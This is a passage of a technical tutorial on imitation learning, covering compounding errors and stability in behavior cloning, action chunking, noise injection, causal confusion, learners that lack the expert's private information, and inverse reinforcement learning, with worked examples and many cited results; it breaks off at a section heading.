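*Exponential stability* is the property that B destroys. Compare two runs of a system, from states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ with actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that, for all such runs,

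$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

A difference may grow at first, by up to a factor of $C$, but then it shrinks geometrically. A system is *open-loop* stable if this holds for the environment alone, with actions fixed in advance. It is *closed-loop* stable under a policy if this holds when the policy picks the actions and $u_k$ is a disturbance added to them. The cart is open-loop stable, and it is closed-loop stable under the expert but not under learner B.

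Cloning works well if the closed loop with the learner is stable. For costs that change gradually with state and action, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the learner's extra cost by $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times its total error on the expert's states, with no further factor for the horizon. Here $L$ limits how steeply the learner's actions change with the state. But the loop can be unstable with a close imitation of the expert even when it is stable with the expert itself.

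### Two systems the learner cannot tell apart

Learner B could have avoided its mistake by ignoring $x$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem in which no such safe choice is available to a learner that copies the expert. The state is a pair of numbers $(x,y)$ and the action is a pair $(u,v)$. With their parameter set to 0.2, the two possible systems are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
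| Next $x$ | $1.2x+0.3y+u$ | $-0.95x+0.3y+u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.3x+0.6y+v$ | $0.6y+v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.2x-0.3y$ | $0.95x-0.3y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.3x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are open-loop stable. Either expert moves the state to $(0,\,0.6y)$ in one step, which removes any error in $x$. The recordings in this part of the problem start at $x=0$ and stay there. Both experts therefore choose $u=-0.3y$ and $v=0$, and their recordings are identical.

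Near the origin, a smooth policy that fits these recordings must behave like $u=ax-0.3y$, where the recordings do not determine $a$. Each step then multiplies an error in $x$ by $1.2+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.95$ in system 2. These factors differ by 2.15, so for any $a$ at least one has a magnitude of 1.075 or more, which multiplies the error by at least 37 over 50 steps. Setting $u=0$ would be stable in both systems but would not imitate the expert. In system 1, the link through $y$ keeps $x$ stable, and the expert's $-0.3y$ cancels that link.

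The learner also needs an initial error in $x$. In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region, where the expert brings $x$ to zero with one action that depends on a curved function of the state. The learner has to estimate this function from $n$ demonstrations, and its estimation error, of typical size $\varepsilon_n$, remains in $x$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every learning method that returns simple policies, some problem in the family gives

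$$\text{expected extra cost}\;\ge\;c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

even though an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states is achievable. Here $M$ limits how quickly the policy's slope changes, and $c$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, each 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed to hold the first term constant. With discrete actions, the worst case grew only polynomially.

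The result assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, since otherwise it could consider only policies that stabilise them, and that it learns from expert recordings alone, without acting in the environment. A "simple" policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random noise, if any, in every state. The bound holds however the learner is trained, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning. It is a worst-case bound, and ordinary robot tasks may be much easier to imitate.

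If the environment is open-loop unstable, restricting the policy no longer helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant cap, for every method that learns only from expert recordings. Their construction needs a state dimension that grows with $\log H$.

They also trained policies on their hard but open-loop stable system. With ordinary cloning, the validation loss fell during training, but the policies performed worse in actual runs. Random actions did better than any learned policy, because the effect of each action soon died out in the stable system. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, did better than cloning with squared error. Executing four or eight actions at a time helped further.

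### Policies that escape the bound

A one-dimensional version shows why the conditions on the policy matter. Let the next state be $1.1x+u$ or $-1.1x+u$, with the sign unknown. Any policy $u=kx$ makes errors grow by a factor of at least 1.1 per step for at least one of the signs. Simchowitz and colleagues describe four policies that avoid this growth.

| Policy | Condition it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
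| Alternate between $-1.1x$ and $1.1x$ | Depends only on the current state | Zero error within two steps |
| Infer the sign from the effect of the previous action | Depends only on the current state | Zero error once the sign is known |
| Toss a coin between $-1.1x$ and $1.1x$ | Same noise in every state | Half the remaining runs reach zero at each step |
| Choose between them by which of many narrow bands contains $\lvert x\rvert$ | Smooth | Zero error within three steps |

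The coin-tossing policy multiplies the error by 2.2 whenever it guesses wrong. A few runs therefore go very badly, but if the cost of a run is capped at 1, an initial error of 0.01 leads to an average cost of at most about 0.016. This policy is not a practical way to control a robot, but action chunking and diffusion policies break some of the same conditions.

### Executing several actions at a time

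With *action chunking*, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before the next observation, so the later actions are based on an earlier state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the environment is open-loop stable.

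To see how, suppose learner B plans its actions in chunks and wrongly believes that the cart follows $x_{t+1}=0.6x_t+u_t$. We leave out its constant error of 0.01. With $u=0.2x$, it expects each step to multiply a deviation by 0.8, so it plans the actions $0.2x, 0.16x, 0.128x, \ldots$ Over a chunk of $\ell$ steps, the real cart multiplies the deviation by $3(0.9)^\ell-2(0.8)^\ell$.

| Actions executed per observation | Deviation after 50 steps, relative to the start |
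|---|---|
| 1 | 117 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.04 |

The learner's model and policy are equally wrong in every row. Longer chunks help because the planned actions fade out and the cart's own stability removes the deviation before the learner can react to it again.

The general theorem requires the learner's policy to be stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts, which may differ from the real ones. If the chunks are long enough, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The required length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action does not give this guarantee.

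Zhang and colleagues tested the theory in simulation. On a difficult tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the length of the predicted sequence mattered less. In this task, the policy output a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards it, which makes the system open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

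Measurements on other manipulation tasks give the stability assumption less support. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in 12 simulated tasks, replayed the rest of the chunk, and measured how the deviation changed. In most states the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it decayed, and replanning at every step rarely turned growth into decay. These results do not refute the theorem, because much of the growth came early, which the definition of stability permits through $C$. But they make it doubtful that passive stability explains most of the benefit of chunking.

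Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that executing sequences of actions may not be necessary. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they could predict a person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking or better. On some other tasks a fixed delay was not enough, but choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking, including on real robots. They compare this random choice to averaging over an ensemble of models. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but much of the reduction seems to come from using older observations.

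### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Chunking cannot stabilize a system that is unstable without feedback. The learner needs examples of how the expert responds to deviations, and one way to collect them is to disturb the expert during recording. In the two-system problem, a small random push would move $x$ away from zero. The expert would then add either $-1.2x$ or $+0.95x$ to $-0.3y$, revealing which system it was controlling.

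*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions and adjusts its size to approximate the trained learner's error. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), DART bounds the covariate shift using the KL divergence between the learner's trajectories and the noisy expert's, and picks the noise that reduces this bound. During data collection on the simulated Humanoid, DART lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. On a real robot grasping objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than behavior cloning on average.

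Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size, not adapted to the learner, is enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially with the horizon if the expert's closed loop is stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth. In half of the trajectories, the robot executes the expert's action plus noise, but the dataset records the action without the noise. The other half have no noise. If $\sigma$ is the noise size and $H$ the horizon, the squared trajectory error is at most of order $H/\sigma^2$ times the squared imitation error on the mixed data, so the bound is linear in the horizon. The noise moves the system furthest in the directions where the learner's own action errors would also grow most, so it does not need to reach every possible state.

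The clean half of the trajectories matters because, when the dynamics are nonlinear, noise makes trajectories drift away from the expert's usual path. With only noisy trajectories, an error of order $\sigma^4can remain no matter how many are collected. In simulation, one round of noisy demonstrations matched DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid, but recording the noisy actions as labels ruined performance.

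Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough, but few skilled operators produce such recordings. Disturbing a robot during delicate work may also be impractical, and several newer methods alter the data instead. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) shift the robot's recorded position but require only the later part of the predicted action sequence to match the demonstration, so the earlier actions can bring the robot back to the demonstrated path. This made policies more robust across 51 simulated tasks. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to recorded expert interventions, using a distribution estimated from the learner's errors, and *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) generates new observation-action pairs from a model of the demonstrations. These methods avoid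 disturbing the robot, but the quality of their corrections depends on the assumptions used to generate them.

### Why generative policies work

Robotics researchers often attribute the success of diffusion policies to their ability to represent several modes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks by comparing flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, with plain regression using the same network architectures. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision.

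If a policy had learned several distinct modes, averaging its samples should often produce a bad action between them. The success rates barely changed:

| Task | Random sample | Initial noise set to zero | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

A flow policy is deterministic when its initial noise is set to zero, so state-dependent randomness contributes little on these tasks. The flow policies also reacted less sharply than regression policies to changes in the observation. Their advantage therefore does not seem to come from either of the ways the coin-tossing and narrow-band policies avoid the difficulty.

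Pan and colleagues also replaced the human demonstrations for Tool-Hang with data from a deterministic policy. The flow policy still scored higher, 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original data. Multiple modes in the data therefore can't explain the whole advantage, but the gap shrank by more than half, so variation in the human data may explain part of it.

Pan and colleagues' alternative is a two-step policy that is deterministic when it runs. It predicts an action, then refines it with a network trained to correct noisy versions of the expert's action. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with squared error. Removing either the training noise or the refinement step eliminated the advantage. All the methods predicted held-out expert actions about equally well, but in slightly perturbed states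 the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to the kinds of actions experts take in nearby states. Pan and colleagues do not have an explanation for this.

Later work also finds few modes in current policies and benchmarks. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found little multimodality in standard robot simulations, where deterministic regression remained competitive. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained diffusion policies often concentrate on one mode per observation because of how the datasets are built. This is a problem if a later procedure needs varied actions to choose from, such as when a robot samples many candidates and executes the best.

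### Performance that swings between checkpoints

Unstable feedback also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a deterministic expert for the simulated walking task Walker2d from 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung widely, even between consecutive updates.

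The cause was the randomness of training on small batches. Each batch moves the weights slightly, which hardly affects predictions on the expert's states but can make the closed loop unstable. On the cart, suppose one checkpoint's action doesn't depend on $x$ and the next checkpoint's action includes a $0.15x$ term. Their errors at $x=0$ can be identical, but their feedback factors are 0.9 and 1.05, so over 1,000 steps the second multiplies a deviation by more than $10^{21}$.

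The swings persisted when Block and colleagues supplied fresh expert trajectories at every training step, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not remove them either. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did reduce them, but slowed training. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

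Here $\theta_{t+1}$ are the latest weights, and a small $\gamma$ means averaging over many updates. For the two cart checkpoints, the average reaction is $0.075x$ and the feedback factor is 0.975, which is stable. Averaging helps when training noise scatters the weights around a good policy, but it can't supply a correction that is missing from the data. In the experiments, averaging greatly reduced the swings and never lowered performance.

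Block and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with 270 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Checkpoints a few updates apart had nearly equal losses but continued the same opening with different plots. Averaging the weights again stabilised training and lowered the validation loss. The experiment shows that small changes in a model can grow as it generates text. It does not show that they damage the text as they damage a walking gait, because a different plot is not necessarily worse.

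## When the learner misreads the causes of the expert's actions

A policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly and still respond to the wrong input. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the second drives well.

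Suppose that in a 1,200-step drive the expert brakes once, for 100 steps, while a pedestrian crosses. The brake light shows the previous step's action, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after it. The rule is therefore right on 99.8% of steps, and more recordings of the same kind will not lower that score. But when the learner drives by this rule, the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on, so the car never brakes.

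*Causal confusion* means relying on an input that correlates with the expert's actions in the recordings but does not cause them. De Haan and colleagues tested for it on five simple control tasks and video games by training learners with and without access to the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Learners that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other learners did but played worse.

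De Haan and colleagues quote another group's results showing the same pattern in driving policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

### Finding the causes by experiment

If the state consists of $n$ separate features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network on all of them by hiding a random subset of features at each training step and telling the network which ones are hidden. They then find the right subset in one of two ways:

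- *Expert queries.* They look for states where the subsets disagree most about the action, and ask the expert what to do there. For the car, one such state has a pedestrian ahead and the light off.
- *Environment returns.* They let the policy act with one subset at a time and record the total reward.

In both cases, a linear regression estimates how much each feature helps, so they do not have to try every subset.

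Using environment returns, the method found the true causes of the expert's actions in two control tasks after tens of episodes. Using expert queries, it achieved higher rewards than DAgger on these tasks with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on one task and tens of thousands on the other. However, expert queries did not help in the Atari games, and using environment returns requires a reward signal, which imitation learners often lack. The method also needs features that separate causes from other information. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one task together, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

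### Repeating the previous action

A learner can make this mistake even without a brake light, because it can often infer the previous action from the last few images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step when the light turns green and the expert drives off, but a car using that policy would never move.

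To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the cloned policy was about a third of that for the expert with the HalfCheetah runner, and less than a thirtieth with the Humanoid. A smoother policy would also be easier to predict, so this alone does not prove copying. But reward tended to be lowest where predictability had risen most, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to run.

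Their remedy uses only the recordings. An encoder summarises the recent observations, and an opposing network is trained to recover the previous action from that summary, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The opposing network is also given the correct current action, so the encoder only has to remove information about the previous action that the current one does not already contain. The method improved performance considerably on a range of tasks.

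Removing one misleading input can leave others. *BPP* (2026) reports that observation histories still often make robot policies worse, and that long histories contain irrelevant patterns other than past actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that depend on the camera's viewpoint or on distracting objects. It notes that, apart from asking the expert during operation, which is expensive, each case has so far needed its own fix.

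### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues attribute these failures to limited data or a restricted policy class, together with feedback from the learner's actions to its inputs, rather than to a confusion about causes. The pedestrian, the light and the previous action are all visible in the recordings, so with enough data on every combination and a flexible enough policy, maximum likelihood would learn to brake for the pedestrian, because the light rule is wrong on two steps of every drive. When they repeated some earlier experiments with better optimisation and different models, plain cloning gave reasonable results.

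The restricted policy class matters in the braking example if the learner detects pedestrians imperfectly. Suppose a policy based on its detector misses the pedestrian on 10 of the 100 steps, and the learner cannot combine the detector with the light. Training then selects the light rule, which makes two errors instead of ten. On the road, the light rule is wrong on all 100 steps with a pedestrian, while the detector policy is still wrong on about ten.

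Reweighting the recorded steps can reverse this choice. The expert spends one step with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, whereas a learner that follows the light spends 100 steps in that situation. If we give that recorded step a weight of 100, the light rule counts as wrong 100 times and the detector about ten times on average. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, estimates such weights by running the learner in a simulator. Because the weights and the policy depend on each other, ALICE updates them in turn, without asking the expert for new labels.

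The learner's actions feed back into its inputs in all three of their regimes. The regimes differ in whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether feedback takes the learner to states the expert never visits.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Cloning with more data and a broad policy class |
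| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings reweighted with a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Expert labels in the learner's states |

Let $C$ be the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. In the Goldilocks regime, cloning loses at most the smaller of $\mu CH\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is recoverability and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states. Reweighting removes the factor $C$, but $\varepsilon$ becomes the weighted error rate, which may be higher, and errors in the estimated weights add to the loss. ALICE's practical benefit is untested on the usual benchmarks because cloning came so close to the expert on most of them that there was little left to improve.

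### When the expert has private information

More data and a larger model do not help if the real cause is missing from the recordings. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings don't include the prize's location, so a model trained on them picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every opened box in its data did, but the true chance is 50%.

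A two-armed slot machine shows how this mistake develops over time. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which is good and pulls it 90% of the time. Let $\theta$ be the good arm, and suppose the learner pulls arm 1 at random and wins nothing. If it *conditions* on its action, as it would on an expert's, the odds that arm 1 is the good one become

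$$\frac{P(\theta=1\mid a=1,\text{no win})}{P(\theta=2\mid a=1,\text{no win})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}=3$$

The factor of 9 would be correct if the expert had pulled the arm. But the learner chose without knowing $\theta$, so its choice carries no information about $\theta$. Treating the action as an *intervention*, written $do(a=1)$, leaves that factor out:

$$\frac{P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1),\text{no win})}{P(\theta=2\mid do(a=1),\text{no win})}=\frac{0.25}{0.75}=\frac13$$

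| Pulls of arm 1, all without a win | Belief that arm 1 is good, conditioning | Belief that arm 1 is good, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Under conditioning, every failure makes the learner more confident in the failing arm. Ortega and colleagues show sample runs of 20 pulls each, with five arms to choose from. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three intervention runs ended mostly on the best one.

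Maximum likelihood trains the learner to condition on earlier actions, because the expert chose all of them in the recordings. The guarantees for cloning do not prevent this, since they assume that the environment responds to the learner as it did to the expert. Here the expert's pulls win 70% of the time and random pulls win 50%, so with $\theta$ hidden, the machine seems to respond differently when the learner takes over.

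Whether the learner eventually recovers depends on how reliable the expert is. Suppose the expert picks the good arm with probability $q$, and the learner is almost certain of the wrong arm. The learner's own pulls raise the log-odds of that arm by $(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ per step on average, while the payouts lower them by $\tfrac12\ln3$. The two amounts are equal at $q=0.75$, and above that value the learner can stay on the wrong arm forever, so a better expert can produce a worse imitator. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in simulations with five arms in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022).

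Language models face the same problem when their own text becomes part of the context. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its guess as information about the menu. They expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when the prompt already makes the hidden facts clear.

### Correcting the belief

*Counterfactual teaching* trains a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The learner acts, an expert who knows $\theta$ reveals what it would have done, and the loss penalises the learner for giving that answer a low probability. The learner's own action stays in the history. On the slot machine, the learner's first pull is random and so unrelated to the expert's answers, which teaches the learner not to treat this pull as evidence about which arm is good. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it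 is needed here even if the learner predicts the expert's recorded actions perfectly.

We cannot generally reproduce this with recordings. If the learner pulls arm 2 where the recorded expert pulled arm 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with arm 2 may come from a machine with a different good arm.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) describes an exception when the hidden fact stays constant during each recording. If every recording shows each action tried many times in every state, the learner can identify the environment solely from how it responds, without treating its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact. Real recordings are rarely that complete, so the paper's practical method lets the learner explore. The method trains a model on the exploration data to infer the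 hidden fact, applies that model to the expert's recordings, and clones a policy that uses the inferred fact.

In general, history and interaction together are enough if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy methods can then match the expert's average reward over a long enough run, while cloned policies may keep losing reward because of their early mistakes. They tested this with a simulated runner whose target speed only the expert knew, though the learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloned policies earned less reward when given the last five steps, but policies trained with DAgger showed no sharp decline.

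### Experts that cannot be imitated

Treating actions as interventions prevents false beliefs, but it does not give the learner information it lacks. If both arms paid out equally often and only the expert knew which one counted as correct, no learner could do better than guessing. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives graphical tests for whether imitation is possible. In the simplest case where it is, the learner sees everything that directly determines the expert's action, so cloning is valid. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also considers noise that affects both states and actions and that even the expert does not observe.

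A learner without the expert's information can do worse than if it had not imitated at all. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the expert knows which of several doors gives a reward of 2, while each of the others gives −2. The learner doesn't know which door is which, so imitating the expert leads it to open one of them at random. With five such doors its average reward is −1.2, so it would do better to leave them closed. The expert never shows it how to be cautious or look for clues, because the expert needs neither. The proposed remedy gives imitation less weight where the learner cannot follow the expert, and relies on reinforcement learning there.

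Robotics researchers often train an expert in simulation with access to the exact state, then train a policy that sees only camera images to imitate it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bound how much reward this policy can lose by how often the best guess of the state from the history is wrong. If that guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the bound allows a loss of up to 20% of the maximum reward over 1,000 steps. Their analysis finds that imitation can compete with reinforcement learning when the environment is deterministic, but that randomness can cause an error no learner can remove. In simulated walking and running, imitation became less competitive as they added noise to the motors. Training the expert with extra noise could help, apparently because its actions then varied more smoothly with the state.

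A language model can also act as its own better-informed teacher. In the method studied by Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the teacher is the same model with a reference solution $R$ added to its prompt $X$. The student writes the response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token $Y_t$. The average loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T\,\Vert\,p_S)+I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

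where $p_S$ is the student's distribution and $\bar p_T$ is the teacher's, averaged over possible reference solutions. The second term measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the solution it sees. If two solutions are equally likely and require different next tokens, this term is $\ln2$, or 0.69 nats, whatever the student does.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. The student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never seen. They argue that once the student is close to the average teacher, updates from individual examples mainly push it to memorise links between questions and solutions. Training was already on-policy, so on-policy data alone does not solve the problem. In their alternative, the correctness of the answer determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher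 is used only to set the size of the change.

The student may learn nothing even when the task is easy. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a string of bits is correct if all its bits are equal, so the student could solve the task by repeating its first bit. The student starts by choosing bits at random, so a ten-bit string is correct once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's string in advance and recommends it at every position. Following this advice always works, but the student can't see that bit, so to the student each recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and training leaves it unchanged.

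Several methods therefore limit how far the expert can use its private information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains the teacher to act only in ways the learner can imitate. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) limits the KL divergence between the informed expert and one without the private information. For self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that private information is riskier the more it reveals about the solution. Restricting the expert makes it easier to imitate but lowers its performance somewhat.

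## Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

The methods so far compare the learner's action with the expert's in individual states, and differ mainly in which states they use. We can instead compare the outcomes of whole rollouts, such as how many steps the car spends on the road. This comparison ranks the two simulated drivers on the 1,200-step road correctly. The expert spends all 1,200 steps on the road, the sloppy learner 1,188 and the careful learner 698, even though the careful learner has a much higher likelihood. But the comparison requires the learner to drive, at least in a simulator, because the recordings contain only the expert's driving.

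### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a training method. They describe each state by $k$ features $\phi(s)$ with values between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected total of each feature under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

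$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)$$

The expected reward of a policy is then $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so the difference between learner and expert satisfies

$$\big|w^*\cdot\mu(\hat\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu(\pi^*)\big|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi^*)\|_2\;\le\;\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi^*)\|_2$$

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals earns the expert's reward whatever the weights are, and it need not copy any particular action.

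*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng use it as one step in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the recordings, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its feature totals, and return to step 2.

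The loop produces several policies. An engineer can pick one by inspection or use a mixture, which selects one policy at random at the start of each run. The best mixture has feature totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The guarantee covers only these totals, so the weights may be wrong.

The number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. For a failure probability of $\delta$, $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ trajectories are enough. With 15 features, the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of losing at most a tenth of the largest possible reward. This is a very conservative estimate. In a highway simulation with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each driving style. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the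 "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The table gives the share of driving time, with later steps discounted.

| | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, demonstrated | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% |
| Nice, learned | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| Nasty, demonstrated | 12% | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Nasty, learned | 13% | 10% | 32% | 58% |

The learned drivers reproduced the collisions closely and the choice of lane less closely. There was no true reward to score them by, so Abbeel and Ng judged by eye that the drivers had learned all five demonstrated styles.

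A second experiment had a known reward. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, only a few regions carried reward, and 30% of the learner's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The method came close to the expert's reward after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied actions needed far more. The comparison favoured the method because it knew the grid's dynamics exactly and its features could express the true reward. If the features cannot express the reward, the learner can lose reward in proportion to the largest error in their best approximation of it.

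### Maximum entropy is also maximum likelihood

Many policies can have the same feature totals. Suppose three routes into town use the motorway for none, half and all of the way, and the expert's average motorway share is 0.7. The expert might take the full motorway route 70% of the time and avoid the motorway otherwise, or mix all three routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al.) chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the expert, which adds no preference beyond the data.

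If the environment is deterministic, that distribution has the form

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad r_\theta(\tau)=\theta\cdot f(\tau)$$

where $f(\tau)$ contains the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$, and $Z(\theta)$ sums $\exp(r_\theta)$ over all possible trajectories. The weights $\theta$ act as a reward, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as likely. For the three routes, $\theta=1.28$ gives probabilities of 15%, 29% and 55%, and an average of 0.7.

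We can find $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the expert's trajectories is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}[r_\theta(\tau)]-\log Z(\theta)$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average of $\nabla r_\theta$ under the model's own distribution, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}[\nabla r_\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[\nabla r_\theta(\tau)]$$

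With a linear reward, this gradient is the expert's feature average minus the learner's. At $\theta=0$ the learner takes each route equally often, so its average is 0.5. The expert's is 0.7, so the gradient is 0.2, and the motorway's weight rises until the two averages are equal. The same formula works when a neural network computes the reward.

Likelihood training can therefore take the learner's own distribution into account. Here it has to, because the gradient of the likelihood depends on the learner's own rollouts. Behaviour cloning also fits the formula, with $r_\theta(\tau)=\sum_h\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)$, but its action probabilities sum to one in every state, so $Z=1$ and the second term is zero. A reward has no such built-in normalisation, and changing it alters the probability of every trajectory, including those missing from the demonstrations.

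Because the method uses maximum likelihood, it still spreads probability when the model is too simple. If the expert takes the full motorway 70% of the time and avoids the motorway entirely 30% of the time, the one-feature model gives 29% to the half-motorway route, which the expert never takes. Adding features that distinguish the routes would correct this.

### Why chance needs separate treatment

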